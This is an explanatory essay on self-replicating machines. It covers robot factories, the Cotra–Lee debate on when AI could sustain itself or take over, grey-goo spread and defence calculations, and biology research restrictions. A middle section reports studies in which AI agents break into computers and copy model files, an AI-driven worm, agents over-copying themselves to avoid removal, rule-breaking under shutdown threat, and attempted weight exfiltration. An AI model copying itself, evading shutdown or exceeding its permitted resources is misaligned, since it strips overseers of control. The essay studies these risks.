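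UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do, so the slogan about robots building robots could mean anything from carrying boxes to doing most of the assembly. In the best-documented comparable case, a humanoid called Figure 02 worked for ten months in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, positioning metal parts for welding. BMW says it helped produce more than 30,000 cars, but it did only one of the many steps in the process. One of UBTECH's models can change its own battery in about three minutes, which removes a small job for people, but the robot still depends on a charging station and the power grid.

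The Economist reported in December 2026, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that robots were getting cheaper very quickly. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000). But more than 60 per cent of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research rather than ordinary work.

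Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, told The Economist that a robot would be able to assemble its own siblings in less than two years. Gajewski argues that AI models can already plan a long task, so once a robot can reliably perform the individual movements, software will be able to chain them together. This is plausible, and will be testable by the end of 2028. But Gajewski has a company to promote, and the argument depends mostly on robots becoming reliable. The Economist points out that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends.

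Even if Gajewski is right, the forecast covers only assembly. A robot that built more robots like itself from delivered parts would affect the people who now do that work, but it would stop when the deliveries stopped. It would be much closer to the Cornell cubes than to NASA's factory.

### The parts that come from elsewhere

A humanoid needs at least three kinds of component that robot factories buy rather than make. The first is chips. Making them involves mining quartz, refining it into very pure silicon, slicing the silicon into wafers and etching circuits on them in a specialised plant. The plants that make the most advanced chips use lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which buys lasers and mirrors for them from other suppliers.

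Strong, light motors usually contain neodymium magnets. To make the magnets, manufacturers separate neodymium from chemically similar metals in the ore, alloy it with iron and boron, grind the alloy to powder, press the powder in a magnetic field and bake it. Bearings need hard, clean steel and balls ground to within a tiny fraction of a millimetre, or the joint will wear out.

Each of these supply chains depends on the others. The machine that grinds the bearings needs chips to control it and motors with magnets in them, and the machines in the chip plant need bearings. So the list of necessary machines is very long but finite, and a large industrial economy already contains nearly everything on it. In 1957 Zuse asked what the simplest workshop was that could grow into a complete industrial plant, and nobody has answered this for a workshop that makes modern robots.

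Designers could shorten the list by accepting worse robots. Some electric motors work without permanent magnets, and plain metal sleeves can replace ball bearings in slow joints. Chips are much harder to replace, because a robot that decides for itself needs a lot of computing power. It could get this by radio from a data centre, but then the system would have to copy the data centre too.

### When AI could manage without people

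*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a discussion between Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who disagree about how soon "self-sufficient AI" could exist. The term means AI systems with enough mines, factories, power stations and robots to keep increasing their own numbers if every person died. No single robot would have to copy itself, because the system would replicate as a whole.

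Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening even within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about what is wrong with present robots. Cotra suspects that their AI limits them more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful, and factories are already making thousands of them. Andon Labs' household test gives Cotra some support, because people controlling a robot vacuum cleaner did far better than AI models controlling the same machine. But the vacuum cleaner has no hands, so the test doesn't address Lee's argument that robots lack the sense of touch needed to pick something up without crushing it. The Economist reports that the best robot hands are as dexterous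 as human ones, but the roboticist Ludovic Righetti told the magazine that they are less sensitive.

Lee's better argument is about durability. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is of little use. Suppose AI needed a million robots to sustain itself. If each lasted two years, factories would have to make 500,000 a year just to replace worn-out robots, which is the planned output of fifty plants like UBTECH's. If each lasted twenty years, five plants would be enough. Long-lived robots would also need fewer spare parts, and so less of everything further up the supply chain.

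Lee draws on his reporting about delivery robots and driverless cars. Six years before the conversation, he watched Starship's small robots carry lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The hardware already worked and the company has since grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere. Cotra suggests that if the output of capable robots were doubling every year, it would make sense to extrapolate, because there would be a clear trend like those for solar panels and batteries. Lee accepts such extrapolation for manufacturing and cost, but not for reliability. Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of situations about ten years ago, and it was very hard to predict how long the remaining fraction would take.

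Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of workers would have taken with them their knowledge of which settings keep a particular machine running. Cotra answers that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge because chip plants can't keep up with demand. She also expects future AI to learn an unfamiliar job by reading, trying it badly and improving. Her point about incentives seems more convincing for chip plants than for the many obscure suppliers behind them, where automation would earn much less. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the jobs at those suppliers.

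Cotra suggests another route, in which very capable AI would direct laboratory work and develop small, partly biological replicators. This would avoid the need for robot hands and most of the supply chains. Lee doesn't rule it out but thinks it might take decades. This route is harder to assess than the one through humanoids because there are no production lines or prices by which to measure its progress.

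The number of people that AI still needs may be a more useful measure than the date when it needs none. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep existing AI systems running. She thinks it plausible that the number could fall to thousands, with AI directing the remaining workers through cameras and earpieces. At that point a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough for AI to take over. Lee thinks thousands is far too low, because the jobs that robots can't finish are spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

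Both named signs to watch for over the next two or three years that would change their minds. Cotra would watch the number of humanoid robots produced, and whether robots get better hands and cope better with unfamiliar situations. If general-purpose robotics made no progress, she would forecast a later date for the robot route. She would also like someone to map the whole AI production chain, showing what people and robots do at each stage, and to track how the human share changes.

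Lee would look mainly at how many humanoids there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easily people can repair them. He expects specialised machines to remain cheaper for most work, with a person to carry parts to them and fix them. Rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would therefore confirm his view, while a steep rise in their numbers, even with clumsy hands, would suggest he was wrong. By this test, Unitree's falling prices and UBTECH's new plant favour Cotra's view, while the large share of robots that still go to shows and laboratories favours Lee's. Figures on how long humanoids last in daily factory work would be better evidence than any of these.

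## How fast runaway copies could spread, and what could stop them

If machines could copy themselves without help, the damage would depend on how quickly they multiplied and how soon people could stop them. The most detailed estimates are for microscopic machines, known as grey goo. Within weeks of Joy's essay, Freitas calculated how long they would take to turn the living matter on Earth into copies of themselves (*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, 2000).

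If nothing limits growth except the speed of copying, the time needed is

t = τ × ln(M / m)

Here τ is the replication time, m is the mass of the first machine and M is the final mass of all the machines. Freitas assumed a replication time of 100 seconds and a first machine of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, or about 70 million atoms. Living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg in total and are about 23 per cent carbon, which is enough for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines made mostly of carbon. The final mass is about 7 × 10³² times the initial mass. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 75.6, so converting this carbon into machines takes about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

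This formula assumes that each part of a new machine starts work as soon as it is finished. If a machine has to be complete before it can copy itself, the mass doubles every 100 seconds, and the 109 doublings take about three hours.

The total time depends much more on the replication time than on the starting mass. Starting with a kilogram of machines would cut the total only by about half, while doubling the replication time would double it. Freitas based his 100-second replication time on Drexler's design for a molecular arm, which nobody has built. Even the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to replicate. The trend line that Freitas and Merkle later drew through organisms and machines gives about 11 minutes for a replicator this small. At that rate, the conversion would still take less than a day.

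### What would slow the spread

The machines would have to reach their food. Freitas assumed that they would drift on the wind at about 10 metres a second, which would take them from one release site to the far side of the Earth in about a month, so an accident in a single laboratory would spread over weeks. But an attacker could shorten the journey by releasing the machines in many places at once. It would take about six hours with 10,000 evenly spaced sites, and 40 minutes with a million.

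Runaway copies would also need the right elements. The published designs for such machines contain far more sulphur than living things or rocks do, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. At that rate, a machine that could otherwise copy itself in two hours would take three or four days, though a designer might find a way to use less sulphur.

Heat is a much stronger limit. Freitas expected the machines to give off about 100 megajoules for every kilogram they built. Converting 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of living matter would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. In his simplified model, the Earth sheds an extra 10¹⁶ watts when its surface is 4°C warmer. At that rate, shedding the heat would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, which Freitas rounds to 20. If the machines worked faster, the Earth would warm by more than 4°C.

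Freitas chose 4°C because he thought climate scientists would notice a change of that size immediately. Twenty months is therefore the shortest time in which grey goo could consume the biosphere without producing enough heat to be noticed right away. He concluded that vigilant monitoring would detect every version he examined early enough for people to respond. He also thought that machines able to eat all kinds of living matter were very unlikely to arise by accident, because they would be very hard to design.

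He was more worried in the near term about simpler replicators, especially ones that consumed a single energy-rich material found almost everywhere. His main example was replicators that consumed the rubber in tyres and the tar in asphalt, and that vehicles would spread from road to road. He thought regular inspection and decontamination might be enough to stop them.

### How much warning people would get

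Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, thanked Freitas for the hard numbers but thought his conclusion far too reassuring. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000), a message to a mailing list, he pointed out that the 20 months apply only to machines designed to hide. He saw little sense in such a design, because people would notice the destruction of New York even if the global temperature had barely changed.

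Without that restraint, the physical limit offers much weaker protection. Freitas also calculated that if the machines let the Earth's average temperature rise to 27°C, the last 17 doublings would take about seven months, compared with half an hour at full speed. Finney replied that this depended on the machines being very wasteful. Plants already build their tissue with less than half the waste heat that Freitas assumed. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, a tenth of Freitas's figure, the doublings would take about three weeks.

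The next day Finney described a worse case, in which someone scatters billions of seeds around the world before any of them starts copying. By his reading of Freitas's equations, the machines would give off enough heat to warm the Earth by 4°C when they had converted only about a millionth of all living matter. They would have to multiply about 70-fold to give off enough heat to boil water, which would take six or seven doublings, or 10 to 12 minutes.

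Finney's times, in minutes, are for the growth in heat output, and temperatures would lag behind it. By Freitas's figure for the heat capacity of the atmosphere, the output at Finney's detection threshold would take about seven weeks to warm all the air by 4°C. Even 70 times that output would take about two weeks to heat the air to boiling point, although plants in contact with the machines could cook in little more than an hour. This delay makes global temperature a poor alarm for fast replicators, because the average would hardly have changed before the machines had multiplied far beyond the threshold. Freitas also recommended two better methods, looking for hot spots with infrared satellites and sampling land, sea and air directly, but Finney doubted that satellites would pick out billions of tiny, scattered sites.

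McCluskey (2000), in a mailing list reply, questioned the heat limit, arguing that killing a forest takes much less energy than rebuilding it as machines. He suggested that replicators could spread destruction about ten times faster than Freitas's limit allows if they used only a tenth of the living matter around them to make copies and stored the rest. He also noted that early detection often fails to prevent disaster, as with AIDS, wildfires and invasions.

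These objections show that waste heat alone would not guarantee enough time to respond to grey goo, though they do not show that grey goo is likely, or even that anyone can build it. Freitas's calculation is more reassuring about an accident at a single site, where the wind would take weeks to spread the copies, than about an attack.

### The same sum for robots

Large robots would multiply much more slowly. Going from 10,000 robots, the planned annual output of UBTECH's plant, to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or about 17 years at one doubling a year. At that rate, six or seven doublings of warning would give people six or seven years to respond, compared with about ten minutes for Finney's goo.

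The doubling time is hard to estimate. NASA's designers assumed one year for their lunar factory. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the research group Forethought also estimated about a year for fully automated factories that use present physical technology, with AI doing all the planning. If doubling took ten years, as the trend line suggests for a factory of that size, the 17 years would become 170. For comparison, an economy growing by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. Nobody has run a factory that copies itself, so all these factory figures are untested estimates, and the two that agree don't confirm each other.

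Growth would probably slow over time, because robots can multiply quickly only while existing industries have parts to spare. Suppose those industries could supply enough chips, magnets and bearings for ten million robots. The first ten doublings, from 10,000 to ten million, might then take a year each. After that, the mines and chip plants would have to double too. If each doubling then took five years, growing from ten million to a billion robots would take about 33 years instead of about seven. Better AI could shorten this by designing plants that are quicker to build, but setting concrete and mining ore would still take time.

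People could also find robot factories far more easily than microscopic machines. A factory needs roads, power lines and deliveries, and a government can cut off any of them. Slow growth would give governments time to act. The greater difficulty may be that they won't want to, because the robots would be useful and profitable for most of those 17 years, and people might depend on them by the time anyone called the growth a runaway. The robots might also resist, if they were capable enough and had goals of their own.

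### Replicators that cannot run away

Engineers can try to make runaway copying impossible from the start. In the broadcast architecture, which Merkle developed, a central computer sends the machines one simple instruction at a time, such as moving an arm by a nanometre, and they stop when the signal stops.

Freitas and Merkle trace the idea to NASA's 1980 study, which noted that people on Earth could supply the lunar factory's instructions, and to Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*, which proposed sending signals to molecular machines as pulses of pressure. Besides being safer, the design allows each machine to be smaller, because it needs no memory for the plans, and lets the operator switch all of them to a new product at once.

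A second safeguard is to make the machines depend on a part or fuel that doesn't exist in nature. With both safeguards, an escaped machine would have neither instructions nor supplies, and Freitas and Merkle think this would almost rule out copying outside a controlled setting. They call a replicator "inherently safe" if it can't evolve and doesn't compete with living things for resources.

Freitas and Merkle point out that an expiry date, set as a limit on the number of generations, does not by itself stop runaway copying, because each machine might still make any number of copies. Limiting each machine to two copies doesn't work alone either, since the population can keep doubling forever. A designer needs both limits. If each machine can make only two copies and copying stops after ten generations of descendants, one machine can have at most 2,046 descendants.

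In "Safe exponential manufacturing", published in *Nanotechnology* in 2004, Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturers don't need small self-replicating machines (Foresight Institute, *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, 2004). Their proposed factory would stay in one place and build products from materials supplied to it. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler wished he had described it from the beginning as "a bulky machine with a fan, small rubber feet" and no more ability to move around than a desktop printer.

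A factory like this, which could make the parts of another, is an autoproductive system. Freitas and Merkle disliked the word because "auto" suggests that the system does everything itself. They suggested "auxilioproductive", from the Latin for help, but that term has not caught on. They agreed about the design, though, and said that engineers had known the idea for decades under other names.

Drexler concluded that nobody had a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require, because fixed factories were simpler and more efficient. This is a good argument that a runaway replicator is unlikely to arise by accident. One mistake wouldn't enable a desktop factory to survive on its own and copy itself from whatever materials it found, just as a faulty throttle doesn't enable a car to find its own petrol.

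The argument from incentives is weaker where outside supplies are expensive. If a system makes a share C of its own equipment, each tonne of equipment from outside can yield

A = 1 / (1 − C)

tonnes in total. Freitas and Merkle give the example of 90 per cent closure, which turns one tonne into ten. At 99 per cent one tonne becomes 100, and at 99.9 per cent it becomes 1,000. A company on the Moon would therefore want to keep reducing the last few per cent, which are also the supplies by which people could stop it.

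### What safe designs do against deliberate misuse

A safe design protects people only if builders use it, so it doesn't stop an attacker from building a different machine that carries the plans for copying itself and runs on natural materials. Drexler accepted that no law of physics forbids such a machine, and wrote that he would now call the danger "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" instead of grey goo.

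The broadcast architecture also creates a new target, because anyone who took over the central computer could direct every machine that received its instructions. Freitas and Merkle compare the design to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends out messages and structures called ribosomes follow them to build proteins. Viruses exploit the same arrangement in cells, multiplying by getting ribosomes to follow viral messages instead. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whose comments Freitas and Merkle quote, was particularly interested in encryption as a defence against such hijacking. Encryption would help against outsiders, but not against a government or company that owned the transmitter and meant to do harm.

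Phoenix and Drexler thought powerful weapons that do not replicate were a more serious danger than runaway copies. Factories that can copy themselves could make such weapons in large numbers. Ten doublings would turn one factory into 1,024, and a country that started a few doublings ahead of its rivals could outproduce all of them. The operators could stop the factories at any time by withholding supplies, but they would have little reason to, since they would want the weapons. An army would probably prefer these weapons to grey goo because it could choose how many to make and where to send them.

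Freitas and Merkle relied on laws backed by defences to deal with criminals and rogue states. They argued that people have always lived among replicators, from horses to viruses, and have generally managed them well. They also argued that every defence against harmful organisms has a mechanical equivalent that should work at least as well. But the record is less encouraging than they suggest, because influenza killed tens of millions of people in 1918 even though nobody had designed it to evade defences.

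### The quarrel over shields

Joy had dismissed Drexler's shield partly because it might attack the biosphere, but Freitas tried to calculate what such a defence would need.

Freitas argued that defenders have three advantages while an attacker's machines are still multiplying. Defenders can prepare large numbers of machines in advance. Their machines can concentrate on fighting, while the attacker's must also copy themselves. And wrecking a complicated machine usually takes less effort than building one. Once the attacker's machines stop copying themselves and start destroying, only the advance preparation remains fully effective.

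His rule for holding an infestation steady divides the time a defender needs to find and disable one attacker by the time an attacker needs to copy itself. The result is the minimum ratio of the defenders' total mass to the attackers'. If attackers copy themselves every 100 seconds and a defender takes ten seconds to deal with each, the defenders need only a tenth of the attackers' mass. Finding the attackers matters far more than destroying them, because if the search takes 10,000 seconds, the defenders need 100 times the attackers' mass.

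Stopping airborne grey goo might require a lot of preparation. Freitas imagined solar-powered machines that made copies of themselves from the air. They would block 1 per cent of sunlight after less than two days and all of it about three and a half hours later. His proposed defence was a fleet of non-replicating machines that would sweep the whole atmosphere with fine nets in about 24 hours. By then the attackers would be multiplying more slowly because they would be shading one another, so the nets could catch up. But the defenders would need to have about 88,000 tonnes of these machines ready at a million launch sites before the attack began.

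To protect plants and animals from hidden infestations, Freitas proposed about 10²¹ microscopic inspectors, which would visit every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. They would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use about as much power as ten large power stations. Finney objected that this defence was among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, yet Freitas had assumed that the attacker's machines would be less efficient than green plants. He wrote that grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" by the time anyone could build the inspectors.

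Joy's fear of an autoimmune attack also looks reasonable at this scale, because inspectors with the same instructions might all misidentify the same kind of healthy cell. One bad update could then make the shield attack an entire species. Random errors would do almost no harm. The inspectors would check about 3 × 10²⁶ cells a year, so wrongly attacking one in a trillion would destroy 300 trillion healthy cells annually, but these would be scattered across all plants and animals.

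Freitas partly answered Joy's objection by preferring defenders that can't replicate, because a faulty shield could then run out of machines. He did not show that the shield could reliably tell friend from foe, and listed that as a research topic. The dispute therefore remains unsettled for nanotechnology, and nobody can test either view without machines that don't exist.

### Whether computer viruses show that defence works

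Software provides a real test, because people have been releasing self-copying programs for decades. Kurzweil found the results reassuring, estimating that computer viruses did damage worth much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computers and networks. Critics said that viruses were a poor comparison because they rarely kill anyone. Kurzweil replied that this made people more willing to write them and less careful about stopping them, and that society would respond far more intensely to a deadly replicator.

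The Morris worm of November 1988 fits his view fairly well. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He had included a limit to keep machines from filling up with copies, but he set it badly, and many computers slowed to a halt. The usual estimate, a rough guess, is that it reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. Programmers at several universities analysed the worm and distributed fixes within days.

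The same episode also supports Joy's argument. Morris apparently did not intend to disable anything, and one badly chosen number in his own safety limit caused most of the trouble. The defenders succeeded after the worm had spread, and they could clean an infected computer and use it again, but a forest or a person destroyed by runaway machines could not be restored.

Two later worms exploited a flaw for which a repair had been available for months but had not been installed everywhere. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, recall that WannaCry disabled hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion of damage later that year. Kurzweil could correctly reply that even $10 billion is tiny beside the value of the world's computers. But his argument shows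 only that people can live with replicators that do limited, repairable damage, and not that they could survive one that leaves no chance to recover after defences first fail.

Each of these worms also carried a fixed list of flaws to exploit, so repairing those flaws stopped it. AI agents may not be limited to a fixed list.

### AI agents that copy themselves

An AI agent copies itself by copying its model (the file of numbers that training produces) and the software that runs it to another computer and starting it there. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute first tested the separate skills this requires. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) set five leading models 86 tasks in obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's files, installing them on new computers and staying there. The researchers found no credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded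 at many of the parts and were improving rapidly. They noted that a model that fails at necessary parts probably can't replicate itself, but one that succeeds at every part might still fail to combine them.

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research then tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They report that an earlier team got a freely downloadable model to copy itself in 70 per cent of attempts, but had given the agent direct access to the second computer. Air and colleagues required the agent to break into that computer first. Their results exclude runs in which the model refused.

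| Model | Released | Runs without refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 (33%) |

The testers gave the agent a lot of help. They told it to break in and make the copy, and gave it the address of a computer with one deliberately simple weakness and no other defences. The computer had enough memory and processing power to run the model, and it stored the login details the agent needed in a place where real systems rarely keep them.

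The developers of Claude and GPT keep those models on their own servers, so the Claude and GPT agents installed a copy of Qwen instead of themselves. Qwen is a model that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. Qwen models did copy themselves, and the best of them succeeded in 16 of 48 runs without a refusal. In one demonstration, starting from Canada, it made a chain of three successive copies on rented computers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, without human help. Air and colleagues had prepared every computer in the chain and stopped the experiment after the third copy.

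A Claude agent resembles a broadcast replicator because it gets its reasoning from Anthropic's servers and stops working if the company cuts it off, unless somebody has stolen the model. An agent running on a downloaded model is more like a replicator that carries its own plans, and the model's developer can't cut it off.

Guan and colleagues used that independence to build a worm. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 computers and other devices that they had seeded with common, known weaknesses. The worm used a downloadable model small enough for a single graphics processor, plus software they had written to guide the model and feed its earlier findings back to it. On average it took control of 73.8 per cent of the network and copied itself to 61.8 per cent, with about five generations of copies. Devices too weak to run the model sent their queries to infected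 machines that could. Many machines could do this, so switching off one of them would not have stopped the worm.

The worm chose its attacks to suit each machine. It also exploited three flaws announced after its model's training had ended, by reading the public warnings about them. A worm like this could therefore use such warnings to attack before most organisations had installed the repairs. However, it spread slowly, going from one machine to about 21 in a week, or one doubling every day and a half on average. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no ability to hide, so the test gives little evidence of how a worm would fare against defenders who were looking for it.

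Whether such copies would spread out of control outside a laboratory depends on how many copies each one makes before somebody removes it. If the average is below one, they die out. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intruder. An agent that made one attempt an hour would make 240 attempts in ten days. Even if only 6 per cent succeeded, it would make about 14 copies. But real computers are much better defended than the test machines, and few computers on the open internet have suitable processors. Air and colleagues think that finding such computers is probably the main obstacle, but they did not test this.

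### Whether agents copy themselves without being told to

All these agents were following instructions. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would make too many copies when nobody had mentioned copying. They put 21 models in charge of an online service and ran ten trials per model in each of two situations. More than half showed what the researchers call a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

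In the first situation, the agent had to restore the overloaded service. Claude Sonnet 4 never made more copies than it needed, while one Qwen model made too many every time. In the second, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process repeatedly removed copies of it. This time, Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine out of ten trials.

The word "self-replication" overstates what the agents did. They used the platform's ordinary command for adding copies of a service, which engineers use every day. They did not have to break into anything or move a model to a computer they did not already control. An agent told to keep a service running no matter what may also be obeying its instructions when it adds copies, however wastefully. The finding is still useful to anyone who runs such agents, because a model that was careful in one situation was reckless in another.

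Zhang and colleagues also reported that the threat of being shut down made one model more likely to break a rule against using the cluster's resources. It made copies in three trials out of ten with the threat and two without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Stronger evidence of unprompted copying is scarce. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own model files in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, but only after researchers had trained it on documents describing plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. They also report that UK AISI had seen no models spontaneously try to copy themselves by the end of 2025, although models' success rate on its replication tests had risen from 5 to 60 per cent in two years.

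Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, gave the evidence for autonomous replication their weakest rating, "speculative", because the two studies they examined pointed in opposite directions. They covered models only up to mid-2025, so their rating doesn't reflect the rise to 81 per cent or the worm. But as they point out, responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities, because it would mean releasing the thing they are worried about.

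Deliberate release is a more immediate danger than escape. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using AI agents than about agents escaping on their own. A criminal can choose a model that doesn't refuse, supply whatever it lacks and start again whenever no copies are left.

A large model leaves traces that defenders can look for as it spreads, because moving it means transferring about 119 gigabytes and running it puts a heavy load on expensive processors. Legitimate AI work leaves similar traces, though. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm's methods to find weaknesses before an attacker does and repair them. They also suggest dividing networks so that one infected machine can't reach the rest.

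Software copies can't make their own computers. They spread quickly because people have already built millions of machines for them to use, and as a last resort people can switch those machines off. But the same machines may be running hospitals, banks and power grids, so the people responsible would have to decide how many they could do without.

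## What restrictions on research have achieved, and which are proposed now

Restrictions on research aim to stop anyone from building dangerous replicators, whereas switching off infected computers deals with copies that already exist. Scientists and governments have tried such restrictions several times, mostly in biology, where the things they worry about can already replicate.

### The treaty Joy took as his model

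President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that peaceful purposes don't justify. Members gave up a kind of weapon but hardly any research. A laboratory may still grow anthrax to test a vaccine, for example.

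The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons, because it still had nuclear weapons, and germs act slowly, are hard to aim and may infect the army that releases them. Joy's essay adds that biological weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to duplicate, so American research might have ended up arming terrorists and hostile states.

The convention has no inspectors, so nobody could check whether other members complied. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

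The Soviet Union violated the treaty almost from the start, although it was one of the three governments responsible for the treaty's official documents. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, which worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons while posing as a civilian maker of vaccines and drugs. The whole weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got a detailed account of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who headed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility for the Sverdlovsk deaths in 1992.

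The failure of this treaty is a fair test of promises without inspections, but not of Joy's whole proposal, which called for much stricter inspections than anything in the treaty. Most other members have apparently complied, perhaps because few of them wanted the weapons. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it thought the visits would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. Joy had foreseen the problem of secrets and suggested new protection for intellectual property.

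### The pause biologists imposed on themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off a few kinds of experiment, such as giving bacteria antibiotic resistance they didn't naturally have. Seven months later about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments.

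Riskier experiments had to be done in more secure laboratories. For many experiments, scientists also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. One strain could not build its cell walls without a chemical that it was unlikely to find in the human gut. Engineers who want replicating machines to depend on an artificial part are using the same idea.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the precautions into guidelines in 1976. It had some power to enforce them because scientists needed its money, and local committees reviewed the scientists' research plans. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, though many followed them voluntarily. At least one laboratory broke them. In 1977 researchers working on the insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used a ring of carrier DNA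 that the NIH had not yet approved. The press and a Senate committee heard about it within the year.

The main drawback of the NIH's rules was delay, and the agency began to relax them after about three years. In 1982 Eli Lilly started selling human insulin made by engineered bacteria. A stricter American rule against using engineered microbes outside sealed laboratories delayed research more. According to an account quoted by Freitas and Merkle, it set back the use of bacteria to clean up oil spills by a few years, until scientists bred better strains without genetic engineering. In large field tests in 1988, bacteria removed oil at about a fifth of the cost of earlier methods.

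No recombinant organism is known to have caused an epidemic. This is weak evidence that the rules worked, because most of the feared experiments turned out to be fairly safe once scientists did them. The organisers of the Asilomar conference deliberately left biological warfare off the agenda, and American guidelines did not stop Soviet weapons scientists from taking up the same techniques at the time.

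### The call not to create mirror life

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria both recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants with very little to stop it.

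In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms, and published a 299-page technical report. Several of them had once regarded such organisms as a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The scientists estimated that the ability to make one was at least a decade away. They did not ask anyone to stop making individual mirror molecules, which are useful in drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

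The danger is plausible but unproven. A mirror bacterium would be at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients in nature, and British government advisers say its reversed molecules might also make it worse at infecting cells. The scientists' case still does not depend on certainty, because nobody could remove a microbe that had spread around the world.

The call is still not binding. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reported in July that governments had not yet set out a policy. The same month, the research organisation RAND published a strategy for preventing anyone in the world from making mirror life. RAND's *Mirror Life* explains that the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing its harms would fail, because knowledge of how to make and modify the organism could spread quickly after the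 first success. Under the strategy, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the United States would start with China and other scientific powers. RAND rejects secrecy because the materials and skills are available around the world, and notes that some laboratories have already announced the goal of building a living mirror cell.

Pravda.ru's *Singapore Establishes Framework to Block Synthetic Mirror Life Creation* states that Singapore's public funders have announced they will not pay for projects to create mirror life, and that the country is introducing compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. But The Straits Times describes screening as something that should happen, so Pravda.ru may have mistaken a proposal for a policy.

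Researchers would also have to agree where the forbidden work begins. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs much easier to produce but also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Researchers have held back so far, but nobody yet has the ability to make a mirror cell.

### Foresight's rules for machines

The central rule of the Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology, drafted in 1999 and 2000, is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Freitas and Merkle helped draft the guidelines, and Kurzweil used the rule as an example of fine-grained relinquishment.

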